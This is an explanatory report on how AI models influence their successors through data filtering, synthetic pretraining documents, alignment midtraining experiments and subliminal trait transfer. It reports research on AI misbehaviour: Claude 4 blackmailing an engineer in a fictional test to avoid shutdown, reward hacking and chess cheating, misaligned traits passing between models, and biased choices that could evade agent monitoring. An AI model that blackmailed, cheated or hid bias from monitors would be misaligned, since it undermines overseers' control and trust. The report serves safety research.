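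A model that scores web pages can change what its successor learns without adding any text to the training data. Typically, a large model rates a sample of pages, and a much smaller classifier learns to imitate the ratings, so scoring billions of pages takes relatively little compute. Niklaus and colleagues use educational-quality scores that run from 0 to 5.

A model trained on pages that scored 4 or 5 averaged 11.82, while one trained on pages that scored 0 or 1 averaged 8.83. The 3.0-point gap is nearly as large as the 3.5-point gain from rephrasing the high-scoring pages with the best prompt. The gap is between opposite ends of the scale, so a developer who filters an ordinary collection would see a smaller gain. Even so, by this measure, selecting human text can matter about as much as rewriting it.

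A filter changes the mix according to simple arithmetic. If a kind of page starts with share a, and the filter keeps a fraction s of those pages and a fraction K of all pages, then:

new share = a × s / K

Suppose half the pages about an illness are clinical articles and half are patients' own accounts. A classifier that scores formal prose higher keeps 30% of the articles and 10% of the accounts, or 20% of all the pages. Clinical articles then make up 75% of what remains. The data still contains no synthetic text, but the model's filtering has tripled the ratio of articles to accounts.

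Since s can't exceed 1, a filter that keeps a fifth of all pages can increase the share of any kind of page at most fivefold, and it can't add material that nobody wrote. A generator doesn't have these limits and can produce a billion tokens on a subject the web hardly covers.

Microsoft AI keeps model-written text out of pretraining but still uses models to select human text. Its pipeline for web pages includes a quality model, classifiers for topic and educational value, and a language model that judges quality. For some websites, a language model also picks out the useful text within a page. Microsoft AI allows it only to keep or remove passages, so it can't insert a false claim. It could still delete a paragraph of caveats, which would change what a reader learns from the page.

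The company also uses a small Qwen model from Alibaba to find documents with similar meanings, such as many students' solutions to the same programming exercise, and keeps a limited number from each group. Another developer's model therefore influences which documents the company treats as redundant, even though the project avoids distillation.

Earlier models can also influence a new model through the tests used to compare recipes. Microsoft AI ranks its experimental models by how well they predict nearly 40 collections of unseen text. Some of these collections contain conversations and coding sessions from internal testing of previous models. A recipe can therefore rank slightly higher because it helps a model predict what earlier assistants wrote, although none of that text is in the pretraining data. The effect is probably small, since most of the listed examples are other kinds of text,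 such as worked solutions and private code.

### Helping to design the recipe

The recipe for a training run specifies which datasets to use, in what proportions and in what order. A small change to it, such as a second pass through the human text, can affect trillions of tokens. A model that makes decisions about the recipe could therefore influence its successor more than a model that writes some of the documents.

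Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. In September, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

The figure uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. "Leads" means the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At the level below, the model does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude works at one of these two levels in more than 90% of the research. It works fully autonomously in none of it, as The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* also reports.

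The 26% doesn't show how often Claude chooses training data. For example, Claude might lead a project to make a program read files faster, which would count towards the index without changing what the next model learns. Anthropic also calls the index a prototype and built it from Slack messages and other internal records.

Outside evidence is mostly about how fast models improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with Anthropic for about eleven weeks and estimated that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with high uncertainty, and found that researchers use the models mainly as assistants. Anthropic removed most of the evidence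 that METR considered most useful, so readers have to take more than usual on trust.

Claude can speed up research without gaining more influence over the next model. If people choose the data mix and Claude only runs the experiments, the next model may arrive sooner but learn much the same things. But any bias in Claude's judgement can reach the successor if Claude recommends one of ten mixes and a busy supervisor approves it.

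Such a bias could be hard to spot. According to Mint, Anthropic screens its agents' actions before they happen, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system looks for problems that develop more gradually and refers about 50 cases a week to human reviewers. But a slightly biased choice between two reasonable datasets wouldn't look dangerous, and reviewers might need to train a model on each dataset to see the difference.

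Anthropic says in its amended prospectus for a stock market listing that it doesn't foresee letting Claude safely design and build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding, according to Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026).

### Which earlier model has the influence?

In open projects, the model that writes pretraining text is often a small model or one from another developer, rather than a company's flagship assistant passing its trained values on to its successor.

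A developer who uses someone else's generator avoids passing on its own flagship's flaws through the generated text, but also loses the benefit of any care taken in aligning that flagship. The generator's habits come from a training process that the developer didn't control and may know little about. A small generator that rewords pages well may still be much worse than a flagship at judging which details of a medical or legal page a reader needs.

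Using several generators dilutes each one's influence only where they differ. Suppose five generators each write 8% of the text, and a context is 10 times as likely in each one's text as in human text. In that context, each generator has a weight of 0.17, and together they have 0.87. If all five tend to end medical answers with the same cautious advice, the successor learns that habit as strongly as it would from a single generator with a 40% share. If they give five different endings, no single one dominates.

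Anthropic's filings provide some evidence that a flagship model helps with its successor's data. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), which is based on the original prospectus, reports that Claude already helps generate and process training data. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* quotes the amended prospectus: "each version of Claude is used to help build the next".

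The *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a centre that studies large AI models, also lists internally generated synthetic data among Anthropic's sources. None of these accounts gives the share of data that is synthetic or the training stage that uses it, so Claude might write mainly post-training examples. The prospectus is also written for investors. It presents the cycle of models helping to build models as a competitive advantage, and it states that no outside party has verified several of its operating metrics.

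### How large is post-training now?

Token counts also understate the size of post-training, which took about 16% of the training time for the larger Olmo 3 model. At many developers, much of the difference between tokens and effort comes from reinforcement learning, because the model has to write long attempts at each problem before it can learn from them.

Few developers publish enough to calculate the split for a leading model, but a rough example gives a sense of scale. Microsoft AI trained three specialist versions of MAI-Thinking-1, one for science and mathematics, one for coding with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety, and it reports runs lasting thousands of steps. Suppose each run took 5,000 steps, with 10,000 attempts per step and 20,000 tokens per attempt (all three numbers are invented). Each run would then produce 1 trillion tokens.

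The three runs would take 8.4 × 10²³ operations, or 12% of the roughly 7 × 10²⁴ used for the base model. This estimate is based on 35 billion active weights and the usual eight operations per weight for each token that the model writes and then trains on. Matching the base model's computation would take about 25 trillion tokens of attempts. The runs' share of chip time would be higher than their share of operations, because a model writes one token at a time, which uses the hardware less efficiently than pretraining does.

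But computation is no better than token count as a measure of influence. In reinforcement learning, when a program marks an attempt as right or wrong, the mark carries at most one bit of information, whether the attempt has 200 tokens or 20,000. In pretraining, the model can learn from every token. Most of those tokens, though, concern things other than the assistant's behavior, while each mark in reinforcement learning bears directly on it.

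In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes its own attempts, and a program can often check the ones in mathematics or code. If developers spend much more on this kind of training, earlier models' share of the total influence could fall even while those models write more of the pretraining text. But no program can check answers for helpfulness or safety, so developers may have another model grade them. That grader might write only a single number for each answer and still have a large effect on which requests the assistant refuses.

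## Do dispositions learned in pretraining survive post-training?

Dispositions learned in pretraining, such as a tendency to admit mistakes or resist shutdown, can survive post-training, especially in situations that post-training doesn't cover. In the main controlled experiment, small models that had read many model-written accounts of well-behaved AI systems made far better choices than an ordinary model, even after identical post-training. Results for larger models are less encouraging. In an OpenAI experiment, the effect mostly faded except on questions that resembled the documents, and in another experiment, 164 contrary examples were enough to reverse it. Anthropic nevertheless trains its commercial models on such documents and reports that the benefit lasts.

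### Earlier work

A base model imitates its training text, including the falsehoods, insults and bad code. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of dealing with this during pretraining instead of afterwards. In the most successful, conditional training, a reward model scores each text by estimating how much people would approve of it, and the language model learns to predict the text given its score. The language model still learns what bad text looks like, but it also learns to distinguish bad text from good. Models trained this way satisfied human preferences much better than models that had ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with feedback, and they performed as well on other tasks.

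*Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes rewriting harmful text instead of scoring it. One of its prompts tells the generator to turn a text into a conversation between a parent and a middle-school-age child. The parent has to keep the original ideas, rephrase the harmful parts and explain why they are sensitive. The generator therefore supplies moral explanations as well as wording.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect pretraining to have a lasting effect. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) treats training as data compression and predicts that further training makes a model lose more of what it learned from small datasets than from large ones. Alignment data, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, is tiny compared with pretraining data. Further training should therefore push an aligned model back towards its pretrained behaviour, a tendency the researchers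 call elasticity.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises the theory as predicting that models resist being aligned and that more deeply aligned models revert faster when disturbed. In the original experiments, training a model away from alignment produced a lower loss than training it towards alignment, and the tendency to revert grew with model size and the amount of pretraining data. However, the theory depends on an assumption about how the data is distributed, and the researchers didn't test the theory over full pretraining and alignment. If the theory holds, text that an earlier model writes for pretraining should have a more lasting effect than text it writes for post-training.

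### An experiment with 1% of the text

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on text about AI systems changes how a model behaves when it acts as one. Web text contains a great deal of science fiction and safety research in which AI systems lie to people or seize power. A model might learn from this text that AI systems behave this way, and then do the same. The researchers call the result an alignment prior, meaning the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model shows when a prompt gives it a particular role, such as an AI assistant.

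For the test, Claude Opus 4.5 read articles, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters about AI safety and wrote 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The misaligned action would help an AI system pursue almost any goal, for example by giving it more power or preventing its shutdown. In one question, an AI system is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or make it appear to follow the specification while staying loyal to the current system's values.

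Six models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and several open models, then wrote documents for each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts. For each question, in about 2,800 documents an AI system takes the aligned action, and in about as many it takes the misaligned one. The documents include news stories, research papers, lectures and film plots, and they explain why the system rejected the alternative. The researchers generated no documents for the 1,503 questions based on textbooks, so that they could check whether the lessons carried over to those questions.

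Finally, they compared models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One was trained on ordinary text. For another, they filtered out documents that mentioned AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, and replaced them with repeats of the remaining text. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus added examples, one with good examples and one with bad, which made up about 1% of the tokens in both stages. In other versions, the examples appeared only in midtraining or only in an extra billion tokens at the end.

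All the models then had the same post-training: two passes through about 2.15 million conversations, followed by training on about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The post-training figures were measured with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

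| Text about AI systems | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions | After post-training, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Mostly filtered out | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Good examples throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Good examples in midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 13.8% | 13.3% |
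| Good examples at the very end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% | 8.7% |
| Bad examples throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 42.3% | 38.0% |
| Bad examples at the very end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% | 38.1% |

Before post-training, good examples throughout cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on the article questions and from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions. Filtering out text about AI also lowered the rate, but by much less. Bad examples throughout raised the rate to 51% on the article questions and made no real difference on the textbook ones.

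On the article questions, the gap between the ordinary model and the one trained with good examples throughout was about 36 points before post-training and 24 after, so about two-thirds of the difference survived.

Midtraining alone produced most of the benefit with a tenth as many synthetic tokens. After post-training, it accounted for about 80% of the improvement when the system prompt asked for honest and harmless behaviour, but only about half without such a prompt. The 500 million tokens of good examples in midtraining were less than 0.1% of the text these models read before post-training, so a predecessor wouldn't have to write much to have this effect.

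This may be partly because the examples came late in training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which used a similar method on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, cautions that a model may give more weight to what it learned last. A developer can also train an existing base model on such documents without repeating pretraining.

Models trained on the good examples scored an average of 2 to 4 points lower across seven tests of general ability. Tice and colleagues call this drop minimal, but the model trained on good examples throughout lost 11 points on both an easy science test and a test of physical common sense. They trained each version only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

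### Why did the model with bad examples improve?

After post-training, the model trained on bad examples from the start chose the misaligned action 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier for post-training to remove. They cite earlier work in which models trained on some toxic text learned to represent toxicity more clearly, which made them easier to steer away from it. Conditional training likewise requires a model to learn what bad text looks like.

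But the safety examples in this post-training mostly taught models to refuse dangerous or abusive requests. They barely covered deceiving a developer or resisting shutdown, so it isn't clear what would have removed those tendencies. The model's misalignment had also fallen sharply early in midtraining, before post-training began, although it was still being trained on bad examples at the same rate. Tice and colleagues found no obvious fault in their setup and have no clear explanation for the drop.

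The results varied with timing. Models trained on bad examples only in midtraining or at the very end still chose the misaligned action about 42% of the time after post-training, more often than the ordinary model. Perhaps training on ten times as many documents helped the first model learn the scenarios better and later recognise the aligned option. Or the result may be an accident of one training run. Repeating the run from several random starting points would help settle this, but the researchers estimate that it would cost roughly $35,000 per model.

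### What the questions measure

Guessing between two options gives a score of 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% could come from guessing on 80% of the questions and picking the misaligned action on a quarter of the rest. In that case, the score would reflect confusion more than a preference for misaligned actions, and the good examples might mainly have taught the model which option is the right answer in this kind of question. But confusion can't explain why the models that were given bad examples late chose the misaligned action 60% to 74% of the time before post-training, which is well above chance. The documents can therefore push behaviour in either direction.

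The documents also closely matched the test. Thousands of them described each situation in the article questions. None described the textbook questions, but those questions covered similar subjects in the same format and came from the same question writer. Tice and colleagues also tried stories that resembled the test less, including a set in which a generator had given classic novels a kind and steadfast AI companion. Hundreds of millions of tokens of such stories worked much less well than the targeted documents, and the researchers say the targeted documents' similarity to the test may be the main reason. On a personality test, the targeted documents barely changed broad traits such as agreeableness, and post-training removed most of their effect on traits such as narcissism.

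The comparison with post-training is also uneven. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the good examples in pretraining covered the tested subjects, while the safety data in post-training covered others. To test whether pretraining is a better place for the lesson, they would have needed another model that learned the same lesson from post-training conversations.

Two public models of similar size show that good scores don't require these documents. With the same system prompt, Olmo 2 7B chose the misaligned action on 7.7% of the article questions and Olmo 3 7B on 13.3%. Both are much more capable than the experimental models and differ from them in many other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

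Tice and colleagues tested for elasticity by training the post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Misalignment rates stayed roughly where they were after post-training and did not drift back towards those of the base models. This counts against the strongest version of the elasticity theory, but it was an easy test because nothing in the new data encouraged bad behaviour.

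The documents were less effective when later training taught something harmful. In some experiments, a model that learns one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Good examples in pretraining did not prevent this. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar failure with Llama 3.3 70B, which was trained on about 200 million tokens of documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Reward hacking means earning a high score by cheating, for example by changing a program's tests instead of fixing the program. The documents were meant to keep a model that learned to cheat from misbehaving in other ways, but they didn't.

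### OpenAI's test with a reasoning model

Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of training for leading models. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an experiment that included it. The researchers took a base model about the size of o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, and trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good examples and another on the same amount of bad ones. A third copy received neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning problems, with no safety training.

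The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but all three did much better than in the original experiment, and the differences between them were smaller. The differences were smaller still on the textbook questions.

The effect largely disappeared in more realistic tests. In conversations, the models trained on good and bad examples behaved about equally well on most measures, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On a test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good ones. In tests where the models worked with some independence, such as on coding problems they could pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores were not significantly different.

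OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may help by making alignment a more prominent subject for the model, however the story ends. If so, one model could influence the next just by writing about a subject, and a developer couldn't predict the effect from whether the documents approve of the behaviour.

This was a failed attempt to extend the original finding, and it tested only one set of documents in one amount. OpenAI added the documents only in midtraining and notes that adding them earlier, or using documents about a model's intended principles, might work better. The good examples did improve behaviour in a blackmail scenario, which is also where Anthropic reports its clearest success.

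### Anthropic's documents about Claude

In a test that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers, including Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute Claude's behaviour mainly to a gap in its post-training. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, while the test has the model act on its own with tools such as email. They argue that in this unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters in dramatic stories. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

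Anthropic responded by training base models on two kinds of model-written text. One kind discusses Claude's constitution, the company's statement of the values and character it wants Claude to have. The other is stories about AI characters who act well. Many of the stories describe ordinary difficult conversations, and none are about blackmail. They narrate the character's reasons and state of mind, including how it sets boundaries or handles self-criticism. Training on both kinds of text reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to the other documents accounted for a 1.3- to 3-fold reduction, depending on the experiment.

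The researchers also ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a model in the Claude Haiku class, Anthropic's smallest. The versions trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage throughout. Anthropic says it has applied the techniques in this work to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so it now trains these models partly on model-written text about how an AI should behave.

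Anthropic's and OpenAI's results don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which reinforced what the documents taught, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to reasoning problems. Anthropic's documents also explain principles and character at length, whereas OpenAI reused documents about specific scenarios. The stories that failed for Tice and colleagues may have used too many tokens on plot and scenery, or small models may be unable to apply a lesson from gentle fiction to a high-stakes decision.

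Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the blackmail tests doesn't show how much the documents contributed, because Anthropic also changed its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models, even Opus 4.5, gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. A model can evidently learn a description of a character without fully adopting it.

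### When fine-tuning points the other way

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when post-training doesn't fully agree with the earlier training documents. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. It can either follow a charter that divides the work by fixed rules or pick the cheapest crew. They trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another copy on the same number of tokens about dispatchers who maximise profit.

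Both copies then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. These examples didn't favor either motive, so the documents determined which one each copy followed. In new cases where the two motives conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

The researchers then changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favour the opposite motive. The changed examples were 300 to 1,200 tokens each, or less than 200,000 tokens in total. The first copy now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. This result fits the earlier argument that a source has most influence in contexts that resemble its own text, since the changed examples used the same task and format as the test.

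The 2% figure makes the documents seem weaker than they were, because the other 98% of the examples were compatible with either motive. Every example that distinguished between the motives contradicted the documents. A developer whose post-training data is consistent wouldn't have this problem. But real post-training often contains mistakes, such as coding exercises that a model can pass by cheating, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on them.

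In conversation, the copy that had switched to the cheapest crew still recited the charter and claimed to prefer rules to profit about as often as the copy that followed the charter. When Baines and colleagues used a different model and replaced the example answers with reinforcement learning, training on the charter affected the model's choices much less. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter but still picked the cheapest crew. A developer who only asks a model about its values could therefore wrongly conclude that the documents had worked.

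The same study also tested whether documents can teach rules that fine-tuning never demonstrates. Fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses. For the other two, training on the charter documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gain was smaller when the documents described those clauses without showing anyone applying them. The documents therefore helped somewhat with clauses that fine-tuning left out, but they weren't a reliable substitute for fine-tuning on those clauses.

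The setting is artificial, and most of the results come from single training runs. Other studies from 2026 also found mixed results, according to Baines and colleagues. In one study, documents about a model's principles helped in several settings but had less effect when someone pressed the model to abandon those principles.

### What a predecessor's writing adds

If these findings hold for larger models, a predecessor that writes about AI behaviour could affect its successor most in situations that post-training doesn't cover. Nobody can write a post-training example for every situation in which an AI system might act on its own. In the Tice experiment, people chose the sources and wrote the prompts, but earlier models produced most of the text. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions and their two answer options, GPT-5.2 helped validate the questions, and other models wrote the documents. Because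 Claude wrote the options, a low misalignment score partly measures agreement with the behaviour Claude presented as good.

The quality of the predecessor's writing can matter a great deal. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 model-written responses to situations much like those in their tests. All the responses avoided the unethical action, but training on them reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When they prompted the generator to also discuss its ethical reasons, training on the resulting responses reduced the rate to about 3%.

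In another dataset, Claude advised people facing ethical dilemmas, then revised its answers with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Training on the revised answers reduced the rate to about 1%, compared with 19% without the revision. These were fine-tuning conversations, so the figures may not carry over to pretraining documents, but in both cases the reasons in the text mattered as well as the action.

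An earlier model's faults can limit the quality of the data it produces. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 to write the advice because Claude Opus 4, the larger model, was more likely to misbehave in the blackmail tests. The company also tried using the model that scores answers during reinforcement learning to select good responses, but this worked less well than simply checking that the assistant had avoided the unethical action. Kutasov and colleagues think the scoring model, like Claude, was poor at recognising good behaviour in these situations.

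A badly written document could teach a model bad behaviour without praising it. For example, a predecessor might write thousands of stories in which an AI system decides against blackmail because the engineers would probably find out. Every story would pass a filter that checks the system's actions, but a successor might learn that blackmail is acceptable when nobody will find out. The experiments described here used documents that were plainly good or plainly bad, so they don't show how much harm such a mistake would do.

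No one has published a comparison of two frontier models that differ only in whether their pretraining included documents about AI behaviour. Tice et al. pretrained their models from scratch, but the models were tiny by current standards. OpenAI and Baines et al. used larger models but added the documents only after ordinary pretraining. Anthropic has applied its methods at full scale, but its published experiments mostly used small and mid-sized Claude models, and it says it has no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. It is especially unclear whether dispositions learned in pretraining would survive months of reinforcement learning in which cheating is sometimes rewarded.

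## Can text carry traits that it never mentions?

Text can carry traits it never mentions, at least when researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on text written by another. For example, a model instructed to love owls can pass on that preference through lists of numbers. This effect, called subliminal learning, is much stronger between copies of the same model than between unrelated models. It is therefore probably a bigger concern when a successor is midtrained from its predecessor's base model than when it is pretrained from random weights, though nobody seems to have tested the second case directly.

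### Owls and numbers

Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025. They gave one model, which they call the teacher, a system prompt saying that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. They had it continue short lists of random numbers with up to ten more, each of at most three digits. A program discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, which they call the student, on the remaining requests and replies, leaving out the system prompt. Finally, they asked the student 50 differently worded questions about its favourite animal, many times each.

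*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students trained on numbers from the owl-loving teacher chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. In another version, the teacher was a model that earlier fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. Its students still picked up misaligned behaviour, even though Cloud and colleagues also removed numbers with negative associations. Animal preferences also passed through code and step-by-step mathematics solutions, though the strength of the effect varied by animal.

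The effect doesn't appear in every model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports it in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker effect in Google's Gemma 3, and almost none in Ministral, a French model. Qwen students trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for students trained on ordinary numbers. But when the teacher's favourite was elephants, dogs or tigers, students became less likely to name it. A simple classifier trained to tell biased sequences from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

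More complicated traits can also pass between models. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in strings of words, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated requests. Training a student on those answers raised its counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the teacher scored 95.2%. Another teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number sequences answered in French 23.5% of the time when the question contained a woman's name, and never when it contained a man's. Training a student on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at chess raised the share of games in which the student tried to cheat from 10.9% to 58.3%.

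In the French and chess experiments, though, the student learned from more than text. At each position, it received the probabilities of the teacher's 32 most likely next tokens, which are far more informative than the single token the teacher wrote. In a test of whether a student could learn to imitate a small random neural network, a student given probabilities explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, while one given only text learned only the answer format. The French rule also passed through text alone, but that took a different kind of teacher and 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000. Synthetic pretraining data is normally text alone, so the letter-counting result is the most relevant of these.

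### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that start from the same weights. In a simplified version, further training changes the teacher's weights by d. If d is small, the teacher's outputs on the training prompts differ from the student's by about Jd, where J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly.

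The student then takes one small step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With a step size of η, its weights change by

step = η × JᵀJd

The inner product of this step with d shows whether the student is moving in the teacher's direction:

d · step = η × dᵀJᵀJd = η × |Jd|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. If, to this approximation, the teacher's outputs on those prompts have changed at all, the student moves at least partly in the same direction. If d came from a small training step towards some goal, such as praising owls, the student's step brings it closer to that goal too.

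The theorem guarantees the direction of the student's change but not its size. For example, a model might have two weights. The first affects only the numbers it writes. The second controls its preference for owls and also slightly affects the numbers, so that the model's output on one prompt is the first weight plus 0.1 times the second. Training raises the teacher's second weight by 1, which raises its output by 0.1. A student trained by gradient descent to match this output perfectly raises its first weight by about 0.1 and its second by only about 0.01, so it gains about 1% of the preference the teacher gained.

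If we add a second prompt whose output is the first weight minus 0.1 times the second weight, the only way to match both outputs is to leave the first weight unchanged and raise the second by the full 1. Enough varied prompts can therefore transmit a whole trait, even if each one barely reflects it.

Cloud and colleagues found a similar effect in a small image experiment, which Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. The teacher is a network with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs that have no meaning. It learns to recognise handwritten digits using the ten digit outputs. A student with the same starting weights learns only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student becomes able to classify digits without ever seeing one.

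The guarantee needs several assumptions:

- Both models have the same architecture and starting weights.
- The teacher's change and the student's step are small.
- The student uses plain gradient descent. The optimisers that developers normally use rescale the step for each weight separately, which can break the guarantee.
- The student sees the teacher's output probabilities, or enough samples to estimate them, and no filter has distorted the samples.

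The theorem doesn't strictly cover the owl experiment, because a system prompt doesn't change the teacher's weights, so d is zero. It fits the misaligned teacher better, because that teacher's weights had changed. One hypothesis for teachers with system prompts is that the prompt shifts the model's internal activations in a fixed direction, and training builds much the same shift into the student's weights. Dubiński and colleagues found that such a shift reproduced only part of what their students had learned about counting letters, so this hypothesis may not explain how skills transfer.

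If the student starts from different weights, with a Jacobian K instead of J, the trait contributes η × KᵀJd to its step. The inner product of this contribution with d is η × (Kd) · (Jd), which can be positive, negative or zero. Transfer is still possible, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, fine-tunes a model with fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. It freezes each of the model's weight matrices and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to the frozen one. The rank limits how many independent directions the change can have. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA at rank 8 trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Cloud and colleagues used rank 8 for their open models.

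Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained Qwen students at many LoRA ranks on 10,000 number sequences per animal. Before training, the students named cats in 9.5% of answers. After training on sequences from a cat-loving teacher, they named cats in 10.7% of answers at rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8 and 1.2% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights (full fine-tuning). They concluded that the effect depends on a lucky choice of rank.

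The effect also depended on context. The 39.0% figure comes from students trained and tested with Qwen's default system prompt, which begins "You are Qwen". The rate fell to 2.6% when the test used an empty system prompt and to 1.0% when the prompt called the model ChatGPT. Switching on the trained matrices only at the word "Qwen" preserved most of the effect, and switching them on everywhere except that word removed it. The preference had apparently become tied to that word, which appeared in every training example.

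Feng and colleagues replied that the peak at middle ranks came from using one learning rate for every rank. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and low ranks need larger steps. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks and fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 sequences, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so only 3% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, however, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

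Repeating a small dataset didn't have the same effect. After 40 passes over 10,000 sequences, high-rank students still showed less of the preference than students that had seen 25,800 different sequences twice. This fits the example with two weights, where adding a second prompt has an effect that repeating the first can't. Feng and colleagues' explanation is that a student can memorise a few thousand sequences, but as the number grows, learning the preference behind them becomes simpler than memorising them all. Low ranks and penalties on large weight changes also make memorising harder, and both increased transfer.

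Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the most transfer, which a developer wouldn't do. When they instead chose the rate at which the students best predicted unseen number sequences, cat and dolphin preferences still passed to the students, but owl and dog preferences mostly didn't. Their results show how much full fine-tuning can transfer, but ordinary training might transfer much less.

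Even so, the claim that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA is too strong. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also observed transfer under full fine-tuning, using plain gradient descent on a model with 160 million weights. The objection about context is stronger, because Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same default system prompt as in training. But a matching system prompt can't be a universal requirement, since Tang and colleagues used base models, which have no system prompt.

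### Related traits, and putting the signal into words

A student may pick up a trait that is close to the teacher's but not the same. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, took sets of 30 colours, cities or animals, trained a student on data from a teacher with each preference, and measured how all 30 preferences changed. Their measure is the average of

log (probability of an answer after training / probability before)

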